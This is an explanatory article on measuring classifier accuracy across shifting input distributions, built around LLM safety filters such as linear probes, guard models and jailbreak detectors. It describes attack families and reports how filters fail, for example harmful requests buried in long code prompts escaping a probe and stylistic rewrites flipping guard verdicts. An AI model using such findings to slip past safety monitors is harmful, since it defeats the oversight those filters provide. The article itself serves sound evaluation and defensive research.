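# Testing a classifier across varied input distributions: how many different test sets a score needs

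## What a test score measures and the two ways it can mislead

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or hip X-rays into those with and without a fracture. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. To test one, its developers run it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training, and count how often it gives the right answer. The share of right answers is its accuracy, which is often the only number people see when deciding whether to use the classifier.

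A test score can mislead in two ways. The classifier may do far worse on inputs from a source that the test set did not cover. It may also still assign high probabilities to its answers on those inputs, so its output does not reveal the drop in performance. More test examples from the original source will not expose either problem.

### A filter for malicious prompts

One example is a filter that guards a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents. These models take instructions as ordinary text, called a prompt, and some prompts are attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts the attacks into four families: plain requests for harmful content; jailbreaks, which wrap such a request in role-play or some other framing to get past the model's safety training; prompt injections, which override the model's instructions, often through text in an email or document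 it reads; and attempts to extract hidden information. The filter gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold.

Small classifiers can do this job. The simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability. The features can be as crude as word counts. A linear probe is a small classifier of the same sort with richer features: the activations of a large model, that is, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt. Fomin's main classifier takes the vector of activations $h$ at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's message and computes

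$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset. At the larger end of "small" sits the fine-tuned encoder, a compact language network such as DeBERTa-v3 whose weights developers adjust on labelled prompts.

All of these classifiers need little computation. Fomin could retrain the logistic regression in minutes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), whose work informed the probes now guarding Gemini, point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the large model already produces the activations when it reads the prompt, so the only extra computation is running the probe. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a linear classifier on word frequencies at $0.17 per million requests, compared with $13.54 for a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters.

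They also tend to learn from few sources. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) was trained on three pooled public datasets. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 1,600 prompts from six datasets. With so few sources, a classifier can do well by relying on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. For example, if every email in the training data is benign, the classifier can learn to label anything that looks like an email as benign.

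### Accuracy, recall, AUC and confidence

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, 100 of them malicious, and the filter flags 80 of the malicious ones and 45 of the 900 benign ones. The filter's recall, the share of malicious prompts it catches, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts it wrongly flags, is 5%. Its accuracy is 93.5%, only slightly better than the 90% that a filter would score by flagging nothing.

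Accuracy combines recall and the false-positive rate, weighted by the shares of malicious and benign examples in the test set. On a test set with only one class, it depends on only one of them. Six of the datasets that Fomin collected are entirely malicious, so accuracy there is just recall, and five are entirely benign, so accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate. When Fomin's probe gets 91% on AdvBench (a list of harmful requests) and 83% on the Enron company emails, the first figure is the share of harmful requests it flags and the second is the share of benign emails it correctly leaves unflagged.

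Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but a classifier with a high AUC can still be useless as a filter. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of a bank of reference prompts, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Against one family of attacks on the Llama-2 model, its AUC was 0.942 but its recall was only 11%. Most of the attack prompts scored higher than most benign prompts but just below the threshold. Loosening the threshold raised false positives from 5.4% to 7.6% and recall from 11% to 100%.

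The confidence score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer. If a filter for malicious prompts gives a prompt a 0.03 chance of being malicious, it labels the prompt benign with confidence 0.97. (This differs from statistical confidence in a measured score, which depends on the amount of testing.) Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 95% of the answers that a well-calibrated classifier gives with confidence 0.95 are right. As Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, calibration is normally relative to one particular distribution of inputs, so a classifier that is well calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to be well calibrated on another.

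Majhi and colleagues found both failures in one experiment. They gathered nine public sources of jailbreak data and trained five classifiers on word and character frequencies. When they mixed the sources and split them at random, the classifiers reached accuracies of about 96%. When they trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five, accuracy fell to between 9% and 29%. A fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 dropped from 96% to 49%. In addition, 72% of the unseen attacks were classified as benign with enough confidence to skip the pipeline's second check, which was reserved for doubtful cases. The confidence threshold was only 0.65, so these classifications were not necessarily near-certain. This happened because a word-frequency classifier gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, and it classifies a prompt as harmless when it recognises nothing suspicious.

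Richer features seem to reduce the drop in score on new datasets but not eliminate it. Fomin's linear probe had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from other datasets.

### Two samples behind one score

Behind every test score there are two acts of sampling. Somebody picks a setting, which is one source of inputs with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a website or a published dataset. Then somebody picks examples from that setting. The settings have a population too: all those in which the classifier might be used. The score in setting $j$ is therefore a sum of three parts:

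$$\text{score}_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true score over the population of settings, $u_j$ is the difference between setting $j$'s true score and that average, and $e_j$ is the random error from which examples were drawn. Adding more examples from setting $j$ shrinks $e_j$ but does not change $u_j$.

In an invented example, two teams each pay for 10,000 labelled prompts to test the same filter. The first team takes all its prompts from one website and measures 96% accuracy, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The second takes 1,000 prompts from each of ten websites and measures accuracies of 97, 96, 95, 93, 91, 90, 88, 81, 72 and 67%, which average 87%. Each of these ten scores has a margin of error of one to three points.

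The first team's score is more precise, and it is right for that team's own website. But it is nine points too high as an estimate of how the filter will score where it is used next, and the team can't tell from its data that the filter scores 72% and 67% on some other sites. A million labels from the same website would cut the margin of error to 0.04 points but add no information about the other nine websites. The second team's average is still uncertain by several points because it covers only ten websites, but that team can see that scores vary between sites. The between-set spread (τ) is the standard deviation of the true scores across settings, and nobody can estimate it from a single test set.

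Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, prove a bound on the error in estimating how badly a classifier does across a given fraction of settings, using $m$ settings with $n$ examples in each. One term of the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the other goes to zero only as $m$ grows.

Medical statisticians have reached the same view from experience. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single test at an outside hospital "only a snapshot", because patients and measurement procedures vary, and both change over time.

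### Three kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the distribution a classifier was trained on and the one it is applied to. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and distinguishes three kinds by which part of that distribution changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
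|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, $P(x)$ | the label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Prior probability shift (label shift) | the share of each class, $P(y)$ | what each class looks like, $P(x \mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | the label for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | the inputs, $P(x)$ |

Long prompts give a stark example of covariate shift. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 14% of these requests in short prompts and 99% when they were planted in very long prompts full of computer code. The surrounding code doesn't make a request less harmful, so the labelling rule stayed the same. The probe averages its score over all the tokens in the prompt, so a 100-token request in a million-token prompt gets one ten-thousandth of the weight. Benign inputs can shift as well. Tehabsim and colleagues set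 a linear probe's threshold for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, it flagged 12% to 26% of the benign ones, depending on the underlying language model and the source of the prompts.

A change in class shares can sharply lower or raise a score while the classifier behaves exactly as before. The five unseen sources in the experiment by Majhi and colleagues yielded 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 benign ones. One word-frequency classifier had a recall of 27% on these prompts and an implied false-positive rate of 7%. Its accuracy was 29%, yet 99% of the prompts it flagged were malicious, because nearly all the prompts in the set were. Suppose the same classifier were run on 10,000 prompts, 100 of them malicious, with both rates held fixed, as the definition of this shift allows. It would catch 27 attacks and wrongly flag 693 harmless prompts.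 Its accuracy would rise to 92%, but under 4% of the prompts it flagged would be malicious.

Real datasets that differ only in their share of positives are hard to find. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. The prediction models' AUCs also differed, ranging from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, so it doesn't depend on the share of positives. The gap therefore suggests that the two groups of patients also differed in ways other than how many had malignant tumours.

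Concept shift occurs when the right label for the same input differs between datasets. For example, *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open filters, labels a harmless question wrapped in a jailbreak template benign because the request does no harm. Another dataset could reasonably label any jailbreak template an attack. Every specialised jailbreak detector in *BELLS-O* had an average false-positive rate above 25% on jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, and one reached 82%. Whether all those flags are mistakes depends on what the operator wants to block, which more test data cannot determine.

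Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that combined shifts were rarer than single ones, and too hard to solve. The first claim looks optimistic for prompt filters. Fomin's datasets differ in format, in the share of prompts that are malicious (from none to all), and in the families of attack they draw on, so a drop in score on a new dataset seldom has a single cause.

### Which settings count, and what the claim is about

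Nobody can say how many test sets are enough without first specifying which settings count. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) observes that no model can cope with test data that is wholly unlike its training data, so every evaluation has to assume some limit on the shifts it covers. A filter for a bank's help desk and a filter for an agent that opens strangers' emails are used in different settings, and the same results can look good for one and poor for the other. For example, when Fomin held datasets out of training one at a time, the probe's accuracy averaged 94% over the five benign datasets and 73% over the six malicious ones.

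The answer also depends on the claim. An average claim concerns the mean score over the population, which an operator with many sites might care about. The mean can hide large differences between groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, report that a classifier of land use in satellite images was 55% accurate in the Americas and 33% accurate in Africa. They usually judge a model by its worst group when, as here, the groups were already present in the training data, but take the average when the hospitals or cameras are new to the model.

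Someone about to install the filter at one new site needs a different claim, one about its likely score there. Eastwood and colleagues express this as a level of error that the classifier stays under with probability α in a setting drawn from the population. The claim describes a typical setting at α = 0.5 and the worst setting at α = 1. A claim about a new setting can be much less precise than a claim about the average, even when both come from the same data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87.

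Fomin's 17 held-out scores (one small dataset was merged into another) have an average of 80.6% and a median of 79.4%, so the average is close to the score on a typical dataset. But three of the scores are below 65%, and the lowest is 43%, on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

That 43% is only the worst result so far. Eastwood and colleagues note that testing in a finite number of settings cannot guarantee worst-case performance without limits on how settings may differ. Van Calster and colleagues add that even good results in tens of hospitals would not guarantee good results in the next one. The problem is harder for a prompt filter than for a hospital model, because attackers choose what to send. Fomin warns that a classifier that does well on unseen datasets may still fail against someone who designs new attacks to evade it.

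## How precisely one test set measures accuracy

Within one setting, the uncertainty in a score comes from $e_j$, the error due to which examples happened to be in the test set. Developers can estimate the likely size of this error from the test set alone. The simplest formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from the setting. Many test sets violate this assumption, and the true uncertainty can then be several times larger than the formula gives.

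### The standard error of an accuracy

Let $p$ be the classifier's true accuracy in the setting, meaning the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of examples. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent scores add up, so the total of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$, and their average, the measured accuracy $\hat p$, has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error:

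$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since $p$ is unknown, $\hat p$ is usually used in its place. By the central limit theorem, the measured accuracy on a large test set roughly follows a normal distribution around $p$ and falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time. This gives the textbook 95% confidence interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$, whose half-width is the margin of error.

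| Examples | Margin of error at 90% accuracy | Margin of error at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beneath every score. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

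### Small test sets and scores near 100%

The top right entry in the table is suspect because the textbook interval for a classifier that gets 99 of 100 examples right is 97.0% to 101.0%, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the classifier gets all 100 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though a perfect score on 100 examples doesn't prove that the classifier is always right.

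The coverage of an interval is how often it contains the true value over many repeated tests, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the textbook interval's coverage can fall far below this even on fairly large sets. When the true error rate is 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 examples and 79.2% with 592. It drops because errors come in whole numbers. A test with exactly one error in $n$ examples gives an interval for the error rate that runs up to about $2.96/n$, which is just above 0.5% with 591 examples and just below it with 592. About 15% of tests have exactly one error, and with the extra example all of their intervals miss the true value.

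The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the unknown $p$ in the standard error instead of replacing it with $\hat p$. It contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, whose two roots are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

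The midpoint lies a little closer to 50% than $\hat p$ does. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, point out that adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the data gives almost the same midpoint. They suggest doing this and then applying the textbook formula, which is easier to remember than Wilson's and works nearly as well.

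The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the accuracy at which a score at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. Its coverage is never below 95% and is usually well above it, so the interval is wider than necessary.

| Method | Interval for 49 right out of 50 | Average coverage with 50 examples |
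|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 94.1% to 101.9% | 90.1% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 89.4% to 99.9% | 96.9% |

The coverages come from Agresti and Coull, who averaged over all true accuracies from 0% to 100%. Wilson's interval can fall well below its average coverage when true accuracy is near 100%. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of about 99.8%, its coverage falls to 84%, because a single error is enough to move the interval off the true value. Brown and colleagues still recommend Wilson's interval for sets of 40 or fewer, and the add-four method for larger ones. For a classifier whose errors are very rare, the extra width of Clopper-Pearson seems worth accepting.

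### Simulated evaluations

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares these methods on simulated tests of a size now common for language models. CLT stands for central limit theorem. Many newer benchmarks hold only tens or hundreds of questions because expert labels are expensive. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 examples), 80,000 sets in all. They then computed intervals by every method and counted how many contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 examples, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

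The bootstrap, another popular method, also fell short. It draws new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If the classifier makes no errors on the original set, it makes none on any resample, so the bootstrap, like the textbook formula, gives a perfect score an interval of zero width.

Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval both came close to their stated coverage. The Bayesian method first treats all accuracies as equally likely. After $S$ right answers out of $n$, its distribution for the accuracy is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. For 49 right out of 50, the interval is 89.6% to 99.5%, almost the same as Wilson's.

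The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the distribution the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which most models did well or most did badly, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as the textbook interval's. Wilson's interval makes no assumption about which accuracies are likely, so its good result is easier to trust.

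The textbook interval performs even worse when scores are high. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports similar simulations for text classifiers. With a true score of 95% and 20 examples, the textbook interval and the basic bootstrap each contained the true score in 66% of simulations.

Miller recommends the textbook interval with large benchmarks in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of examples. At intermediate sizes, whether it works depends on how rare errors are, as the drop at 592 examples shows. Wilson's interval is just as easy to compute at any size, so there is little reason to use a simpler one.

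### No errors in n examples

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on $n$ examples. If its true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of such a result is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $-\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. A perfect score on 100 examples is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

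Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) tell surgeons to keep it in mind when a report on an operation lists no complications. The limit is one-sided and puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on the upper end. Agresti and Coull give $3.69/n$ as the equivalent for a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. A single error raises the one-sided limit to about $4.7/n$.

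Showing that an error rate is very low takes many test examples. To show that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless prompts, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. A filter that barely met this standard would still block about 1,000 harmless prompts a day if it received a million of them.

### Recall depends on the number of positives

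In all these formulas, $n$ is the number of examples used to compute the score. Accuracy uses the whole test set, recall uses only the positives, such as the malicious prompts, and the false-positive rate uses only the negatives.

The filter in the earlier example was tested on 1,000 prompts, 100 of them malicious. Its accuracy of 93.5% has a Wilson interval of 91.8% to 94.9%. Its recall of 80% is measured on only the 100 malicious prompts, so its interval is wider, from 71% to 87%. Another 10,000 harmless prompts would narrow the intervals for accuracy and the false-positive rate but not the interval for recall.

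The same arithmetic applies to a figure from the jailbreak experiment by Majhi and colleagues. Their unseen sources held only 100 benign prompts, so the implied false-positive rate of 7% could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. In a stream with 9,900 benign prompts, that range means roughly 340 to 1,360 false alarms.

Anglin calculates that a developer needs 145 positives to measure a recall of about 90% to within 5 points at 95% confidence, and 245 to measure a recall of about 80%. If 1% of the prompts in a setting are malicious, a random sample needs about 14,500 prompts to yield 145 malicious ones, so developers usually collect positives separately.

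Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, depends on the number of prompts flagged. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is not a proportion, so Wilson's formula does not apply to it. Anglin instead adds one invented example to each of the four possible outcomes (a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct pass) and then bootstraps. In simulations, this raised coverage to about 95%.

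### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

Two classifiers tend to find the same examples hard. Comparing their separate intervals ignores this and makes the difference between them look more uncertain than it is. A paired comparison works with $d_i$, the first classifier's score on example $i$ minus the second's, which is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the average difference is $\sqrt{\text{Var}(d)/n}$, where

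$$\text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

Suppose classifier A gets 92% of 1,000 prompts right and classifier B gets 90%. Treated as separate tests, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.5, so B might be the better one. But suppose A alone is right on 40 prompts, B alone is right on 20, and on the other 940 they are both right or both wrong. The margin is then only 1.5 points, and A is very probably better. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, a developer would need about 1,170 prompts, by the sample-size formula that Miller gives:

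$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Bowyer and colleagues found that this kind of interval was also too narrow on sets of 100 or fewer examples, and they offer a Bayesian version. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian version deteriorates beyond about 125 examples, so it is best kept for small sets.

### Examples that come in clusters

So far we have treated every example as an independent draw from the setting. But a set of jailbreaks may consist of 50 templates with 20 harmful requests inserted into each, and a hospital's test set may hold many images of each patient. A filter that recognises a template will probably catch most of the prompts built on it, so the twentieth prompt from a template adds much less information than the first. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) makes the same point about repeated recordings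 of one person, so its bootstrap resamples whole participants.

The cost is easy to work out when clusters are of equal size. Suppose there are $k$ clusters of $m$ examples, so $n = km$. Let $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ be the variance of one score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two examples in the same cluster. The total score of one cluster has variance $m\sigma^2$ from its individual examples, plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. Adding up the $k$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives

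$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{k\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$ is the design effect, a term from survey research, where interviewers often sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry the same information. With 50 templates, 20 prompts each and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 208 independent ones.

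| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Effective sample size | Margin of error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 | 8.5 points |

Writing more prompts for the same templates soon stops helping. However large $m$ gets, the effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho$, which is 250 for 50 templates. (Whole test sets can be correlated too, for instance when they share sources.)

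Real clusters differ in size, and $\rho$ is rarely known in advance. Clustered standard errors handle both problems. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on example $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ for the average score, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If the examples in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations tend to have the same sign, so the sum is large and the standard error grows. If the examples are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

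Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. If the clusters were equal in size, the three ratios would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the 0.2 in the worked example is within this range.

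Whether to make this correction depends on where the classifier will be used. Anglin asks whether the people in the test data are the whole group or a sample from a larger one. Differences between templates cause sampling error if attackers will use new templates, but not if a filter will only ever receive the 50 in its test set. The correction also matters little when a developer draws prompts at random from all of a setting's traffic and so gets only two or three from each person. In Anglin's simulation of that case, the ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage.

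### When there are few clusters

A clustered standard error is a poor estimate when there are few clusters. In simulations of clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it still contained the true value too rarely on small data sets. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly had the right coverage, and again the simulated data came from the same model. The researchers knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative.

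Anglin has since tested one. It multiplies the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, and puts the result into Wilson's formula. The t-distribution has fatter tails than the normal distribution, especially when there are few clusters. With ten templates, $t$ is 2.26, so the effective sample size in the table's last row falls from 48 to 36.

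In Anglin's simulation, between 5 and 50 people each contributed about 30 texts, the true score was 90%, and the correlation $\rho$ was about 0.1. Intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score about 65% of the time, compared with close to 95% for the corrected intervals. Bowyer and colleagues simulated much stronger correlations, often around 0.5, so it is unclear whether the correction would work as well on their data.

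Clusters also weaken the $3/n$ rule, and a test without errors can't show whether errors cluster. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports on trials with this problem, in which children received repeated treatments and none had an adverse event. The researchers calculated the upper limit three times, assuming correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For a filter that makes no errors on 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, the same three assumptions give upper limits of 0.3%, 3.2% and 6%.

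## Building test sets that differ in style, domain and difficulty

The intervals in the previous section apply only to the setting the examples came from. To find out how a classifier does elsewhere, developers need test sets that differ from its training data in known ways. Most differences are in style, domain or difficulty. Style is the form of an input, such as its wording or layout. Domain is where the input comes from or what it is about. Difficulty is how hard the input is to classify compared with others from the same source. A dataset downloaded from the internet usually differs in all three at once, so developers have to build test sets that vary each one separately.

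### Style

Developers test style by rewriting labelled examples, such as by paraphrasing a prompt, putting it into dialect or turning its paragraphs into a bulleted list. Each rewrite should keep its original's label, so the paired comparison from the previous section applies, and any difference in score comes from the change in style. For images, developers commonly test a classifier of photographs on sketches of the same kinds of object. These sketches aren't copies of the test photographs, so there are no pairs, and the objects and poses change along with the style.

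In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a chatbot's response is safe. These models have one to nine billion parameters, which makes them much larger than a linear probe. The researchers had another language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, and paraphrase its own responses. The same model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

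Each guard gives a response a safety score from 0 to 1 and labels it safe if the score is 0.5 or higher. The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos computed it separately for originals that scored 0.25 or lower (confidently unsafe), 0.75 or higher (confidently safe) and in between. They also rewrote responses in four unusual styles: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk.

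| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, in between | Flips, confidently safe | Flips, confidently safe, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.8% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% | 12% |

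The last two columns show that ordinary paraphrases almost never changed confident "safe" predictions, but the unusual styles changed between 6% and 49% of them. A developer who had tested only ordinary paraphrases would have missed these changes.

The other columns need more careful interpretation. An original counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the label, so the flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, ten of them would give a flip rate of about 40%. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell in the confidently unsafe group. The flip rate also ignores the true label, so some flips may correct a mistake.

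The main danger in a style test is that the rewrite changes the right answer. In the study, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The rewrite is ordinary security advice, so the higher score may well be correct.

Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. The judge accepted 57% of the pairs that were close in meaning and 10% of the others. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close, largely because only a quarter of all the test pairs were. Most attempted paraphrases are close in meaning. If the judge had the same acceptance rates on a pool in which 80% of the paraphrases were sound, about 96% of those it accepted would be sound. The true figure is probably lower, because a bad paraphrase is a near miss and harder to spot than an unrelated sentence.

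A safer check is to have people label a sample of the rewrites without seeing the originals. If their labels differ from the originals' on 5% of the sample, even a perfect classifier would change its answer on about 5% of the rewrites. Including a plain paraphrase by the same rewriter also helps, since a language model leaves its characteristic phrasing in everything it rewrites.

A classifier can also learn to predict the label from an example's form. *Defusing Explosive Prompts (2026)* describes a test of detectors for attacks hidden in documents. In an early version, the malicious examples were bare attack sentences of about 20 words and the benign ones were documents of about 120, so a classifier could get nearly everything right from length alone. The fix was to insert each attack into the middle of a document, so that both classes had similar lengths.

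### Domain

A domain test needs only labelled examples from another source or on another topic, with no rewriting. Of the three types of test, it is the closest to installing a classifier at a new site. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a new source usually has different class proportions and labelling rules.

WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues that supplied the satellite example earlier, has ten datasets in which every example carries a domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Five of them show the range:

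| Task | Domains | Score without the shift | Score on new domains | Same test domains in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| Naming animals in wildlife photos | 323 cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Finding wheat heads in field images | 47 imaging sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| Identifying genetic treatments of cells | 51 lab batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
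| Completing computer code | 8,421 code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for the wildlife photos, where Koh and colleagues averaged F1 over species so that rare species count as much as common ones.

The last column matters because a new domain may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and any detector finds crowded wheat heads harder to pick out. Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the accuracy on domain $Q$ of a classifier trained on domain $P$. The drop that a developer sees on moving from $P$ to $Q$ has two parts:

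$$A(P \to P) - A(P \to Q) = \underbrace{[A(P \to P) - A(Q \to Q)]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{[A(Q \to Q) - A(P \to Q)]}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

Training on the new domain would remove only the part of the loss caused by the shift. Measuring that part exactly takes a full training set from the new domain, which hardly anybody has. For the wheat and cell images, Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training data with examples from the new domains and tested on the remaining new-domain examples. The wheat score rose from 49.6 to 63.3, so the shift caused at least 13.7 points of the loss. Its full effect may be larger, since the retrained model had to fit the old and new domains together. The 23-point drop for tumours has no such control. It is also noisy, since scores on the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs.

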